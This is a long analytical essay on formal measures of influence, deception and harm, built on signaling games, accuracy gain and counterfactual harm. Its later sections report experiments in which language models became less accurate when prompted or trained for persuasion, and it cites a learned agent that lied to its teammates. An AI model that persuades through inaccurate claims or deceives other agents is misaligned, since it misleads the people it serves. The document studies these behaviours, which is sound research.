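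Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, let only the speaker learn and gave the listener full knowledge of the speaker's current policy. When their interests differed, the speaker never settled on a policy. It kept inflating its reports of low values, and the listener kept correcting for it. But the messages remained highly informative, and in the simulations both sides did better than in the best equilibrium possible in Crawford and Sobel's theory. A speaker that keeps changing its policy therefore needn't harm a listener who always knows the current one. Blumenkamp and Prorok's frozen agents couldn't adapt, and the newcomer more than doubled its score by misleading them.

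## Measures of whether beliefs move toward the truth

Blumenkamp and Prorok decoded their newcomer's messages and found that they were false, which showed that it was lying. An influence measure could similarly score whether a message moves the target's beliefs toward or away from the facts. This requires knowing what the target believes and what is true.

### The information in a signal

Philosophers who work on this often start from Brian Skyrms's book *Signals* (2010). Skyrms uses sender-receiver games, in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who can't see it chooses an act. The sender is the influencer and the receiver is the target. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, sets out Skyrms's measure of the information that a signal $m$ conveys about one possible state $s_i$:

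$$\log_2\frac{P(s_i\mid m)}{P(s_i)}$$

This is the logarithm of the state's probability after the signal divided by its probability before. When the guide at the fork says the left bridge stands, the traveller's probability for that state rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives 0.85 bits. His probability for the other state falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which gives −2.32 bits.

To get the total information in the signal, Skyrms weights each of these numbers by the state's new probability and adds them up:

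$$\sum_i P(s_i\mid m)\,\log_2\frac{P(s_i\mid m)}{P(s_i)}$$

For the traveller, this is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. The formula is the KL divergence from his old beliefs to his new ones. The weights are his own probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on which bridge is really standing. It is 0.53 bits for both the true report and the lie.

The total resembles the influence score because, as Martínez notes in *Deception as Cooperation*, Skyrms defines the same quantities for the receiver's acts as for states of the world. Replacing the states with the acts in the total gives the influence score. Measuring beliefs instead of actions therefore doesn't by itself help an observer tell truth from falsehood. It does separate some of the guide's five acts from the others, since the threat, the cleared tree and the frightening story all convey zero bits about the bridges.

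Averaging over many messages doesn't show whether beliefs move toward the truth either. Freeborn points out that a receiver may be wrong about how often each message is sent, and corrects for this by weighting each message's total by its actual frequency. But the totals still come from the receiver's beliefs. Suppose the traveller trusts two guides equally, but one is right 90% of the time and the other is wrong 90% of the time. If each guide names the two bridges equally often, both average 0.53 bits on the corrected measure.

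### Accuracy gain

The remedy is to look only at the state that is actually true. If $s^*$ is that state, the accuracy gain from a message is

$$G(m)=\log_2\frac{P(s^*\mid m)}{P(s^*)}$$

The accuracy gain is one of the numbers that Skyrms's total averages. After the true report, the traveller's accuracy gain is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. The lie lowers the probability he gives to the true state, so his accuracy gain is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The two acts have the same influence score, but their accuracy gains have opposite signs.

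Accuracy gain is also a difference between two KL divergences. Fallis and Lewis point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that the divergence from a distribution that gives the truth a probability of 1 equals the logarithmic rule, a standard measure of inaccuracy. The traveller starts 1 bit away from the truth. The honest guide brings him to 0.15 bits away, and the liar leaves him 3.32 bits away.

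The lie lowers the traveller's score by more than the true report raises it because the score is logarithmic. Someone who starts from even odds can gain at most one bit, even if he becomes certain of the truth, but his possible loss has no limit. An unlimited loss may seem too harsh, and the main alternative is the Brier rule, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth. On that rule, the true report reduces the traveller's inaccuracy by 0.48 and the lie increases it by 1.12. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the two rules, since philosophers haven't agreed on which is right. With only two possible states, both rules always give the same answer about whether a message helped, because a lower probability for the truth means a higher probability for the only falsehood.

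### Average gain and misplaced trust

A single message can mislead by bad luck, so it's useful to know what a speaker does to a listener's beliefs on average. Let $p(x,m)$ be how often state $x$ and message $m$ really occur together. The correct posterior, $p(x\mid m)$, is the probability that someone who knew the speaker's habits would give to $x$ after hearing $m$. The listener's actual belief is $q(x\mid m)$, which may be different. Suppose the listener's beliefs before the message are correct. The average accuracy gain is then

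$$\mathbb{E}[G]=\sum_{x,m}p(x,m)\,\log_2\frac{q(x\mid m)}{p(x)}$$

Multiplying and dividing the fraction by $p(x\mid m)$ splits the sum in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[G]=\sum_{x,m}p(x,m)\,\log_2\frac{p(x\mid m)}{p(x)}-\sum_{x,m}p(x,m)\,\log_2\frac{p(x\mid m)}{q(x\mid m)}$$

The first sum is the mutual information between the world and the message. The second is the average KL divergence from the correct posterior to the listener's actual belief. So

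$$\mathbb{E}[G]=I(X;M)-\sum_m p(m)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(x\mid m)\,\big\|\,q(x\mid m)\,\big]$$

The listener's gain is the information the messages carry about the world, minus a penalty for trusting the speaker too much or too little. In the table below, the traveller is always 90% confident in what the guide says, and only the guide's reliability changes.

| How often the guide is right | Information in his messages about the bridge (bits) | Penalty for misplaced trust (bits) | Average accuracy gain (bits) |
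| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.152 | 0.848 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 73% | 0.159 | 0.166 | −0.008 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.737 | −0.737 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 2.536 | −2.005 |

The influence score is 0.531 bits in every row because the traveller reacts to all these guides in the same way. The guide who is wrong 90% of the time conveys the same amount of information about the bridge as the guide who is right 90% of the time. A traveller who knew that a guide was wrong 90% of the time could do the opposite of what he said and gain 0.531 bits, but the trusting traveller loses two bits.

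The 73% row matters more in practice, since few speakers are wrong nine times out of ten. A guide who is right 73% of the time can still leave a listener slightly worse informed than before if the listener assumes he is right 90% of the time.

The penalty is zero if the listener knows how reliable the speaker is, and mutual information is never negative, so no speaker can mislead such a listener on average. This result about beliefs parallels the argument that a free listener doesn't lose by listening.

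### Misleading signals and deceptive ones

A negative accuracy gain shows that a message misled someone, but not that the message was deceptive. The traditional definition of deception requires an intention to cause a false belief, so it doesn't work for insects. Skyrms wanted a definition that covers fireflies and even bacteria, and that counts shifts in probability as well as outright beliefs. Fallis and Lewis give the example of such a shift in poker, where a big bet may create just enough doubt to make an opponent fold.

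Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He calls it deception if the sender sends misinformation systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) takes "systematically" to mean a pattern of misinformation, not just a single instance.

Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea but argue that Skyrms's definition of misinformation is too broad. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities go from one third each to a half, a half and zero. If the ball is under the first cup, the probability of a false state (that it's under the second) has gone up, so Skyrms's definition implies that you have been misled, even though you have only learned that the ball isn't under the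 third cup. The accuracy gain is positive, at log₂(0.5/0.333) or 0.58 bits, which seems right.

Skyrms's definition also works poorly when evidence arrives in steps. Suppose the first of three states is true. One piece of evidence moves your probabilities from one third each to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a second moves them to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Each step raises the probability of a false state, so each counts as misinformation. Yet together they raise the probability of the true state and lower the probabilities of both false ones. The accuracy gains from the two steps add up, with 0.26 bits from the first and 0.32 from the second.

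With three possible states, the rules for measuring accuracy can also give different results. If your probability for the truth stays at one third but the rest of your belief moves onto a single falsehood, the logarithmic rule records no change. The Brier rule records a loss, because it penalises error more when it is concentrated on one answer. So the logarithmic measure used here can miss a speaker who makes someone surer of one wrong answer without changing their probability for the right one.

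#### The firefly problem

Under accuracy gain, a standard example of animal deception awkwardly stops counting as misleading once the deceived animals adapt. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. When the imitation was new, a male who saw the signal would have taken it as strong evidence of a mate and been misled. Once evolution has adjusted the males' response, they treat the signal only as evidence that a female of one genus or the other is nearby, which is true.

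Suppose that on a given evening a male firefly has a 5% chance of meeting a mate, a 5% chance of meeting a predator and a 90% chance of meeting neither. Mates and predators flash equally often, so a flash raises both chances to 50%. If the flash comes from a predator, she eats him, even though his accuracy gain is log₂(0.5/0.05), or 3.32 bits.

Fallis and Lewis accept the implication and say that the mature signal isn't deceptive, although they agree that it seems deceptive. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* compares this position to that of a business executive who wondered whether a lie is still a lie when everyone knows about it. But in a separate paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis offer a new account of what a signal means. On this account, mimicry does mislead the receiver, even though he learns that he is facing either the real thing or a mimic.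 An observer using this account must know the signal's content as well as its effect on the receiver's probabilities.

#### Whether the sender must gain or the receiver lose

For Skyrms, the sender's benefit takes the place of intention in the traditional definition. If a misleading signal benefits the sender, natural selection or learning can reinforce it, so the receiver isn't misled by accident. Fallis and Lewis keep this condition but drop the requirement that the receiver lose out. White lies told to spare someone embarrassment are still lies, and the receiver's loss doesn't help explain why the sender keeps sending the signal. Skyrms himself didn't think it mattered much whether the requirement was included.

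It is hard to choose a baseline for measuring the sender's benefit. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the truth. Fallis and Lewis construct a game in which a misleading signal earns the sender 4 but the sender would have earned nothing if the receiver had known the truth, so the sender benefits by Skyrms's standard. But another available signal misleads nobody and would have earned the sender 12. Selection would make the misleading signal rarer over time, so a sender who uses it may just be making a mistake.

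In another of their games, the sender earns 5 from the misleading signal and 2 from the only alternative, but would earn 10 if the receiver knew the truth. Selection favours the misleading signal, and Fallis and Lewis count it as deceptive, but the sender loses by it on Skyrms's comparison. Whether the sender benefits therefore depends on the baseline, and accuracy gain can't show which baseline is right because it doesn't include payoffs.

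Two other definitions of deception do not depend on whether the receiver is misled. Fallis and Lewis report Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that a use of a signal is deceptive if it would undermine the signal by becoming more common, as false alarms do. *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (McWhirter 2016) defines deception by reference to the whole population of senders. For example, if most people say "I love you" only when they mean it, listeners learn to believe it, and someone who doesn't mean it can exploit that belief.

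McWhirter's proposal fits the formula for average accuracy gain quite closely. The listener forms beliefs that are right for the average speaker, and the penalty term measures how wrong they are for this particular speaker. But a message with a penalty isn't necessarily misleading. Fallis and Lewis describe a rogue whose signal rules out one of three states, while the same signal from the rest of the population only makes that state less likely. A listener who takes the rogue for an average speaker is too cautious. The penalty is 0.32 bits, but he is still 0.26 bits better informed than he was before the signal.

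Martínez objects more generally to judging signals one at a time. He argues that the sender and receiver jointly manage a channel of communication, and that a channel which respects both their interests equally may still contain individual signals that count as deceptive on Skyrms's definition. A game in Fallis and Lewis's paper shows how much an assessment of one signal can differ from an assessment of the whole channel.

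In this game, the females of an imaginary species are equally often terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, and a male has to choose where to mate. An amphibious female does better on the beach than in the water, but the male would prefer the water if he knew her type. She therefore sends the signal associated with terrestrial females 22% of the time, and terrestrial females send the amphibious signal equally often. This keeps males unsure enough to choose the beach. When an amphibious female sends the terrestrial signal, the male's accuracy gain is −0.58 bits, and Fallis and Lewis count the signal as deceptive. But a male who knows how often each type sends each signal gains 1.08 bits on average. The females therefore count as misleading males if one scores that single signal, and as informing them if one scores the average over all signals.

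### True statements, mistakes and threats

These debates concern simple signals with no meaning apart from how senders use them. Human speech allows some further tests of the measure.

#### Misleading truths and selective facts

Suppose the right bridge is standing, and the guide says that he crossed the left one on Monday. This is true, but the flood came on Tuesday. If the traveller concludes that the left bridge is 90% likely to be standing, his accuracy gain about the bridges is −2.32 bits, the same as for the lie. This is an advantage of scoring beliefs rather than statements, since a fact-checker who looked only at the guide's words would mark them as true.

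Selective reporting works similarly. Suppose half of all hotels are good, and each guest's review is favourable 75% of the time for a good hotel and 25% of the time for a bad one. The owner of a bad hotel has four reviews, only one of them favourable. A visitor who saw all four would put the chance that the hotel is bad at 90%, an accuracy gain of 0.85 bits. The owner shows her only the favourable review, which is genuine. If she takes it for a typical review, she puts that chance at 25%, and her accuracy gain is −1 bit.

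Keeping quiet is harder to classify. If the owner shows no reviews and the visitor infers nothing from this, her accuracy gain is zero, although he could easily have told her the truth. To count his silence against him, an observer has to compare her with a visitor who saw all the reviews. Philosophers generally distinguish keeping someone ignorant from deceiving them. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, argues that Skyrms overlooked this distinction when he claimed to have found games in which every signal deceives. The receivers in those games know less than they could have, but nobody misleads them.

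#### Honest mistakes

Steffi's honest mistake about the Friday talk has the same accuracy gain as a deliberate lie in the same words. A liar can also score higher than an honest speaker. If a guide wants to mislead the traveller but is wrong about which bridge has fallen, he will accidentally send the traveller to the intact bridge, producing an accuracy gain of 0.85 bits.

A long record helps a little in identifying a dishonest guide, since liars are probably wrong more often than honest people. But an incompetent guide could have the same record, so telling the two apart requires evidence of what each believed and intended.

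#### Irrelevant facts

Accuracy gain is always measured on a particular question, which someone has to choose. If the guide tells the traveller which of 1,024 equally likely tickets won last night's raffle, and the traveller becomes certain, his accuracy gain is 10 bits. That is nearly twelve times his gain from the true report about the bridge, but it doesn't help him at the fork. A speaker scored on total accuracy gain could get a high score by telling people unimportant facts.

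It is sensible to restrict the measure to questions that bear on the target's decision, but an observer has to know something about the target's goals to identify them. Even then, the measure misses the effect of the frightening story, because the story doesn't change how accurate the target's beliefs about the bridges are.

#### Threats

Threats are the most serious difficulty. Suppose the traveller thought there was a 1% chance that anyone would fine him for taking the right road. The guide threatens to do it, and the traveller now puts the chance at 99%. If the guide means it, the traveller's accuracy gain about the fine is log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.6 bits. This information bears directly on his choice of road, and the measure scores the coercive threat much higher than the honest guide's report.

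If the guide is bluffing, the accuracy gain is −6.6 bits. The measure therefore correctly distinguishes bluffs from sincere threats, since only bluffs deceive, but it doesn't show that both are coercive.

Accuracy gain also cannot separate a threat from a warning. Suppose a passer-by tells the traveller that the guide will fine him for taking the right road. The traveller's belief about the fine changes by the same amount, so the accuracy gain is again 6.6 bits. But the passer-by has done the traveller a favour, while the guide was describing a danger he had created himself.

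### Persuasion experiments that checked the facts

Experiments with language models, the programs behind chatbots, show how much influence and accuracy differ in ordinary conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 UK adults who each talked with one of 19 models. The model tried to persuade the participant of a stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the stance before and after the conversation, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group.

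The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims the models made. Another language model with access to web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset of claims. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

The researchers tried eight prompts based on different theories of persuasion. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion the most, by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just told it to be as persuasive as it could. Giving people facts is close to what philosophers mean by rational persuasion, but this prompt also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

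Suppose a trusting listener starts at even odds on each claim and ends up 90% confident in it. By the earlier arithmetic, she gains an average of 0.15 bits per claim at 78% accuracy but loses an average of 0.36 bits at 62%. The more persuasive prompt would therefore turn a model that informs her into one that misinforms her. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers didn't measure how far participants believed each claim.

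Training could improve either persuasion or accuracy without improving the other. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. For the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no reliable effect on persuasion.

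Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims themselves did not make the models persuasive. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This is a fairly weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also had no positive association with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The models seem to have persuaded people by making many claims, and to have become less accurate as they made more.

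Later experiments support the same conclusion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The models shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human typing speeds and message lengths, the models made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them.

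Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. With so few groups, that difference is weak evidence, and groups that made more claims also differed in other ways. Better evidence comes from individual listeners, whose sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

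These participants resembled the traveller, who trusts good and bad guides equally. If listeners respond to true and false claims in the same way, an influence score will be the same for both, and how much the listeners learn will depend on the speaker's accuracy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

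Neither set of experiments measured accuracy gain directly. The researchers scored the accuracy of what the persuaders wrote and asked participants how much they agreed with a policy. A policy stance isn't true or false in the way a factual claim is, so a shift in agreement can't count as a move toward the truth. Checking each claim on its own would also miss a misleading selection of accurate claims. To measure accuracy gain, researchers would have to ask participants about the underlying facts before and after the conversation, and record how confident they were in their answers.

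They would also need to choose when to ask people about their beliefs. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If changes in factual beliefs fade at a similar rate, a score taken right after the conversation would overstate both the lasting benefit of a true claim and the lasting harm of a false one.

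Conspiracy theories would be a better subject for such a test than policy stances, because they are usually claims about what happened. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which AI persuaded people to give up conspiracy beliefs and another in which it persuaded people to adopt them. Influence scores could be equally high in both studies, but accuracy would rise in the first and fall in the second.

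## Measures of benefit and harm to the target's goals

The traveller who learned last night's raffle result gained ten bits of accuracy but was no closer to crossing the river. A *benefit test* classes an act of influence by whether it leaves the target better or worse off by the target's own goals. If $U$ is the target's utility, $a$ is the influencer's act and $\bar a$ is a baseline act that the influencer could have performed instead, the benefit of the act is

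$$B(a)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\bar a]$$

The influence score compares how the target behaves in two cases, whereas this formula compares how well the target can expect to do in them. The result can be positive or negative, and it can be large even when behaviour doesn't change. If the guide clears the trees from both roads, the traveller is still equally likely to take either, so the influence score is zero, but he is better off by 2.2.

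### The benefit of the guide's five acts

Suppose the baseline is a fork with no guide, where the traveller crosses half the time and his expected utility is −0.825. He crosses 90% of the time after the true report and 10% of the time after the lie.

For the other three acts, suppose the guide chooses which road to favour without regard to which bridge stands, so the traveller still crosses half the time. Suppose also that the guide collects any fine he has threatened, and that dread affects the traveller's choice without itself making him worse off.

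| What the guide does | Chance of crossing | Average cost of climbing and fines | Expected utility | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clears a tree | 50% | 0.22 | 1.155 | +1.98 |
| Tells the truth | 90% | 2.2 | 0.275 | +1.1 |
| Tells a frightening story | 50% | 2.2 | −0.825 | 0 |
| Threatens a fine | 50% | 2.42 | −1.045 | −0.22 |
| Lies | 10% | 2.2 | −1.925 | −1.1 |

The order is mostly sensible, with positive scores for both kinds of help and negative scores for the lie and the threat. The test also distinguishes the threat from the cleared tree, even though both have the same influence score and the same gain in accuracy about the bridges.

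The sizes of the scores are less convincing. The lie scores five times as badly as the threat, and a harsher threat would score as less harmful. If the fine were 5 instead of 2.2, the traveller would take the right road less than 1% of the time. The influence score would rise to 0.94 bits, but his expected loss would shrink from 0.22 to 0.03. If a threat always worked, he would never pay a fine, and the measured harm would be zero.

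### Influence on other agents' expected rewards

Researchers who train teams of agents had a practical reason to look at values as well as actions, because an agent rewarded for any influence over its teammates may waste time on influence that gains the team nothing. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019) compares two ways of rewarding influence. The first uses mutual information to measure how much an agent's position and action help to predict where its teammate goes next.

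The other measure, called the value of interaction, has the same structure but uses action values in place of log probabilities. An action value is the total future reward an agent expects after taking a given action in a given situation. The value of interaction is the teammate's action value given what the influencer is doing, minus its average over what the influencer might have been doing.

Wang and colleagues tested both rewards in a maze with one large room and three small ones. A switch in the large room opens all three doors, each small room has a switch for its own door, and two agents must reach one particular room to earn anything. One agent can let the other through using six combinations of switch and door, but only two lead to the reward. After 7,400 training updates, the mutual-information reward still did not distinguish between the three doors. By then, the value-of-interaction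 reward distinguished the two useful combinations from the others, and agents that used it performed better.

Fayad and Ibrahim (2021) later found the opposite in nearly the same maze. In *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, they report a success rate of 46% for mutual information and 34% for the value of interaction after 20,000 updates. The value of interaction did better in their other comparison, where two agents had to push a heavy box together. One difficulty is that agents have to learn the values before they can use them. In a simpler maze, Wang and colleagues also found that the value-based reward took longer to settle.

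The value of interaction can be positive or negative, which is an advantage for classifying influence. But its baseline is an average over the influencer's habits, so it can give a habitual threat a score of zero, as the influence score can. The values also include exploration bonuses, which are not part of the task. And the tasks were fully cooperative, so an agent that harmed its teammate would have lost the same reward itself.

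Fayad and Ibrahim designed a different measure. They choose one agent as the influencer and note what it currently observes and does. They then train copies of its teammates' value estimators on past experience, altered so that the influencer always does that same thing. Finally, they calculate

$$F=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}\big(Q_i-y_i\big)^2$$

Here $n-1$ is the number of teammates, $Q_i$ is teammate $i$'s estimated action value, and $y_i$ is its target value, the reward it has just received plus a discounted estimate of future reward. The influencer learns to make $F$ small while pursuing its own reward. Fayad and Ibrahim reason that a small gap between $Q_i$ and $y_i$ means the teammates are reaching their goals faster.

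That interpretation is doubtful outside a team. The squared gap is the same whether a teammate does better or worse than it expected, and it is zero for an agent that expects no reward and gets none. $F$ seems closer to a measure of how predictable the teammates' rewards are. In the experiments, the influencer also pursued its own reward, which was shared in the team battles, so it had a separate reason to help.

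### Deception as regret

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, use the listener's reward to define deception. Their example is a seller who describes a house to a buyer, who must decide whether to view it. The buyer starts with some beliefs about the house, updates them using a model of how honest the seller is, and then takes the action that looks best. If $r_L$ is the listener's reward, $b_0$ is its beliefs before the message and $b_1$ is its beliefs afterwards, the regret is

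$$R=\mathbb{E}[r_L\mid \text{acting on } b_0]-\mathbb{E}[r_L\mid \text{acting on } b_1]$$

Their printed formula subtracts in the other order, but their text makes clear that positive regret means a loss. They call the speaker deceptive if the regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. The lie at the fork has a regret of 1.1, and the true report has −1.1. Intention doesn't affect the label, so Steffi's honest mistake counts as deceptive if Paul would otherwise have gone to the talk and enjoyed it.

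The reward $r_L$ can be what the listener gains in its task or how accurate its beliefs are. If the reward is accuracy, regret is in effect the reverse of accuracy gain. The two versions can give different results. For example, if a woman is always twenty minutes late and a friend tells her that the 8:20 train leaves at 8:00, she ends up with a false belief but catches the train she wanted.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared the definition with ordinary judgement by asking 50 people to rate how deceptive a speaker was in three kinds of conversation. The table shows how closely each measure matched their ratings.

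| Correlation with people's ratings | House sale | Nutrition advice | Small talk between colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret in task reward | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Regret in accuracy of beliefs | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Both combined | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The combined measure had an advantage because a regression set the weight of each part, so the difference between the first two rows is more informative. People seem to call a speaker deceptive mainly for leaving someone with false beliefs, and less for making them worse off, so a benefit test is a poor substitute for a test of deception.

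Abdulhai was also the first author of *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, which redefines deceptive regret as the size of the change in the listener's beliefs, instead of using the listener's reward. The honest guide and the liar would then have the same regret, and the paper acknowledges that this definition can't distinguish updates toward the truth from misleading ones. It proposes measuring how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth, and reports that this agreed with human judgements of deception better than the other metrics it tested.

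The original definition also mishandles threats, because it changes what the listener believes but holds the facts fixed, including the fine. A traveller who didn't know about the fine would take the right road half the time and lose 1.1 on average. The threatened traveller takes it 10% of the time and loses 0.22 on average. His regret is −0.88, so the guide who threatens him counts as altruistic. Like accuracy gain, the definition doesn't distinguish a threat from a warning. The threat helps the traveller compared with facing the fine unannounced, even though it harms him compared with having no guide.

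### Counterfactual harm

Any comparison of averages can also hide losses to particular people. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. In both cases 80% survive, but half of those killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

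Richens and colleagues start from the *counterfactual comparative account* in philosophy, on which an act harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. Let $U_a$ be what a person gets after the act, and $U_{\bar a}$ what the same person would have got after the baseline act. Then

$$\text{harm}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;U_{\bar a}-U_a)\big]\qquad \text{benefit}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;U_a-U_{\bar a})\big]$$

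"Counterfactual Harm" proves that benefit minus harm equals the change in expected utility. In its example, two treatments each raise expected utility by 0.3. The treatment that kills nobody has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, while the other, which kills some patients, has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1.

The guide's acts split in the same way. Suppose a traveller's mood on a given day would be the same with or without the guide, so an act that favours the left road never sends anyone to the right. Half of all travellers would have gone left anyway, 10% go right regardless, and the other 40% go left only because of the guide.

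| What the guide does | Benefit | Harm | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clears a tree | 2.09 | 0.11 | +1.98 |
| Tells the truth | 1.1 | 0 | +1.1 |
| Tells a frightening story | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Threatens a fine | 0.55 | 0.77 | −0.22 |
| Lies | 0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |

The story scores zero because its benefit and harm cancel out. It moves a fifth of travellers from the fallen bridge to the standing one and another fifth the opposite way. Even clearing the tree does some harm, because it draws a few people away from the standing bridge.

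An observer who cares more about harm than missed benefits can give harm extra weight, as Richens and colleagues do. If harm counts double, the story scores −0.55 and the threat −0.99. In their model of the drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced harm by 90% but reduced the treatment's effect by only 2%.

The split between benefit and harm depends on what the same person would have done otherwise, which no experiment can observe directly. If travellers made a fresh random choice in each case, a few who would have found the standing bridge by luck would miss it after hearing the truth. The true report would then cause 0.14 of harm and 1.24 of benefit, with the same net gain of 1.1. Richens and colleagues assume a causal model of the situation to determine the split. Without one, they can still put an upper limit on the harm.

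### Choosing the baseline

Richens and colleagues let whoever is asking the question choose the baseline. In one of their examples, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have liked. If the baseline is that she keeps them, she does him no harm. But if she is a shop clerk and Bob has paid for the clubs, the natural baseline is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him.

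The effect of clearing the tree can change sign for the same reason. Suppose the town pays the guide to clear both roads every morning, and today he clears only the left one. Compared with having no guide, the traveller is still 1.98 better off. But with both roads clear, he could have expected 0.5 × 2.75 = 1.375, and now he can expect only 1.155. Against that baseline he is 0.22 worse off, the same loss as from the threat. Philosophers use a similar choice of baseline to separate threats from offers.

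Another possible baseline is what the target would have got if it had understood what the influencer was doing. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can't fully model a more sophisticated opponent, in settings including a repeated ultimatum game. Suppose the proposer has 10 to divide and pretends to be too stubborn to offer more than 2, although a responder who saw through the act could have held out for 5. A responder who accepts 2 gains 2 compared with not playing, but loses 3 compared with seeing through the bluff.

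An agent that used only the first comparison would accept every such offer. Alon and colleagues instead let the weaker agent watch for behaviour that its model of the opponent doesn't predict, and stop relying on that model when it sees some. The agent might then quit a game, apparently against its immediate interests, to make exploitation less worthwhile for the opponent.

The baseline also has to specify what other people would have done. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so a simple comparison shows no harm. They solve this by holding Eve's behaviour fixed and changing only Alice's. The same method would detect the harm from a guide's lie even if his brother was waiting round the bend to tell the same lie.

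But holding others' behaviour fixed is not always right. Richens and colleagues compare two cases with the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes a dollar from a man who was about to lose two to another thief. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. They want to say that the thief did harm and that, in the relevant sense, the shooter didn't. This requires ignoring what the other thief would have done but counting what the torturer would have done, and the formula doesn't specify when to do each.

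*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default act. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an act does harm if it causes the target to end up below that utility, and the test for causation can hold some other facts fixed. Richens and colleagues object with the case of an officer who leaves a soldier to drown. One enemy sniper will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if he doesn't. The soldier dies either way, yet under this definition the officer harms him, because the rescue would have worked if the first sniper had still held his fire. Using a default utility also requires someone to decide how well off the target ought to be.

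### Actual results and disputed goals

The score also depends on luck. The scores for the threat, the cleared tree and the story are averages over both possible states of the bridges. The story scores +1.1, the same as the true report, when the left bridge is standing, and −1.1, the same as the lie, when it is down. A threat on a lucky day and a cleared tree on an unlucky one both score +0.88.

Richens and colleagues provide two formulas, one for the harm an act did given its outcome and one for the harm to expect beforehand. Compensation for the traveller should depend on the actual result, while the expected result is a fairer basis for judging the guide. However, the expected result doesn't always show whether the guide was coercive. If he knows which bridge stands and threatens to fine anyone who takes the other road, the expected benefit is +0.88 despite the threat.

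These measures also require someone to supply the target's utilities. Designers of a game can look them up, but a person's behaviour alone doesn't reveal them, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. The story scored zero only on the assumption that dread doesn't lower the traveller's utility. If an hour of dread on the right road is as bad for the traveller as the fine, the story scores −0.22, the same as the threat. An influencer who supplies the estimate himself can justify almost anything by claiming to know what the target really wants.

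### Influence that changes what the target wants

The traveller's goal of crossing the river never changes, but some influence changes the target's goals. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show people.

Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week and spends eight reading and two watching videos. She values an hour of reading at 3 and an hour of video at 1. After a few months with a new app, she reads for two hours and watches for eight, and values reading at 1 and video at 4. Without the app, her habits would have stayed the same, but she would have come to value both at 2.

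| Tastes used to judge the change | Value of her old week | Value of her new week | Benefit of the app |
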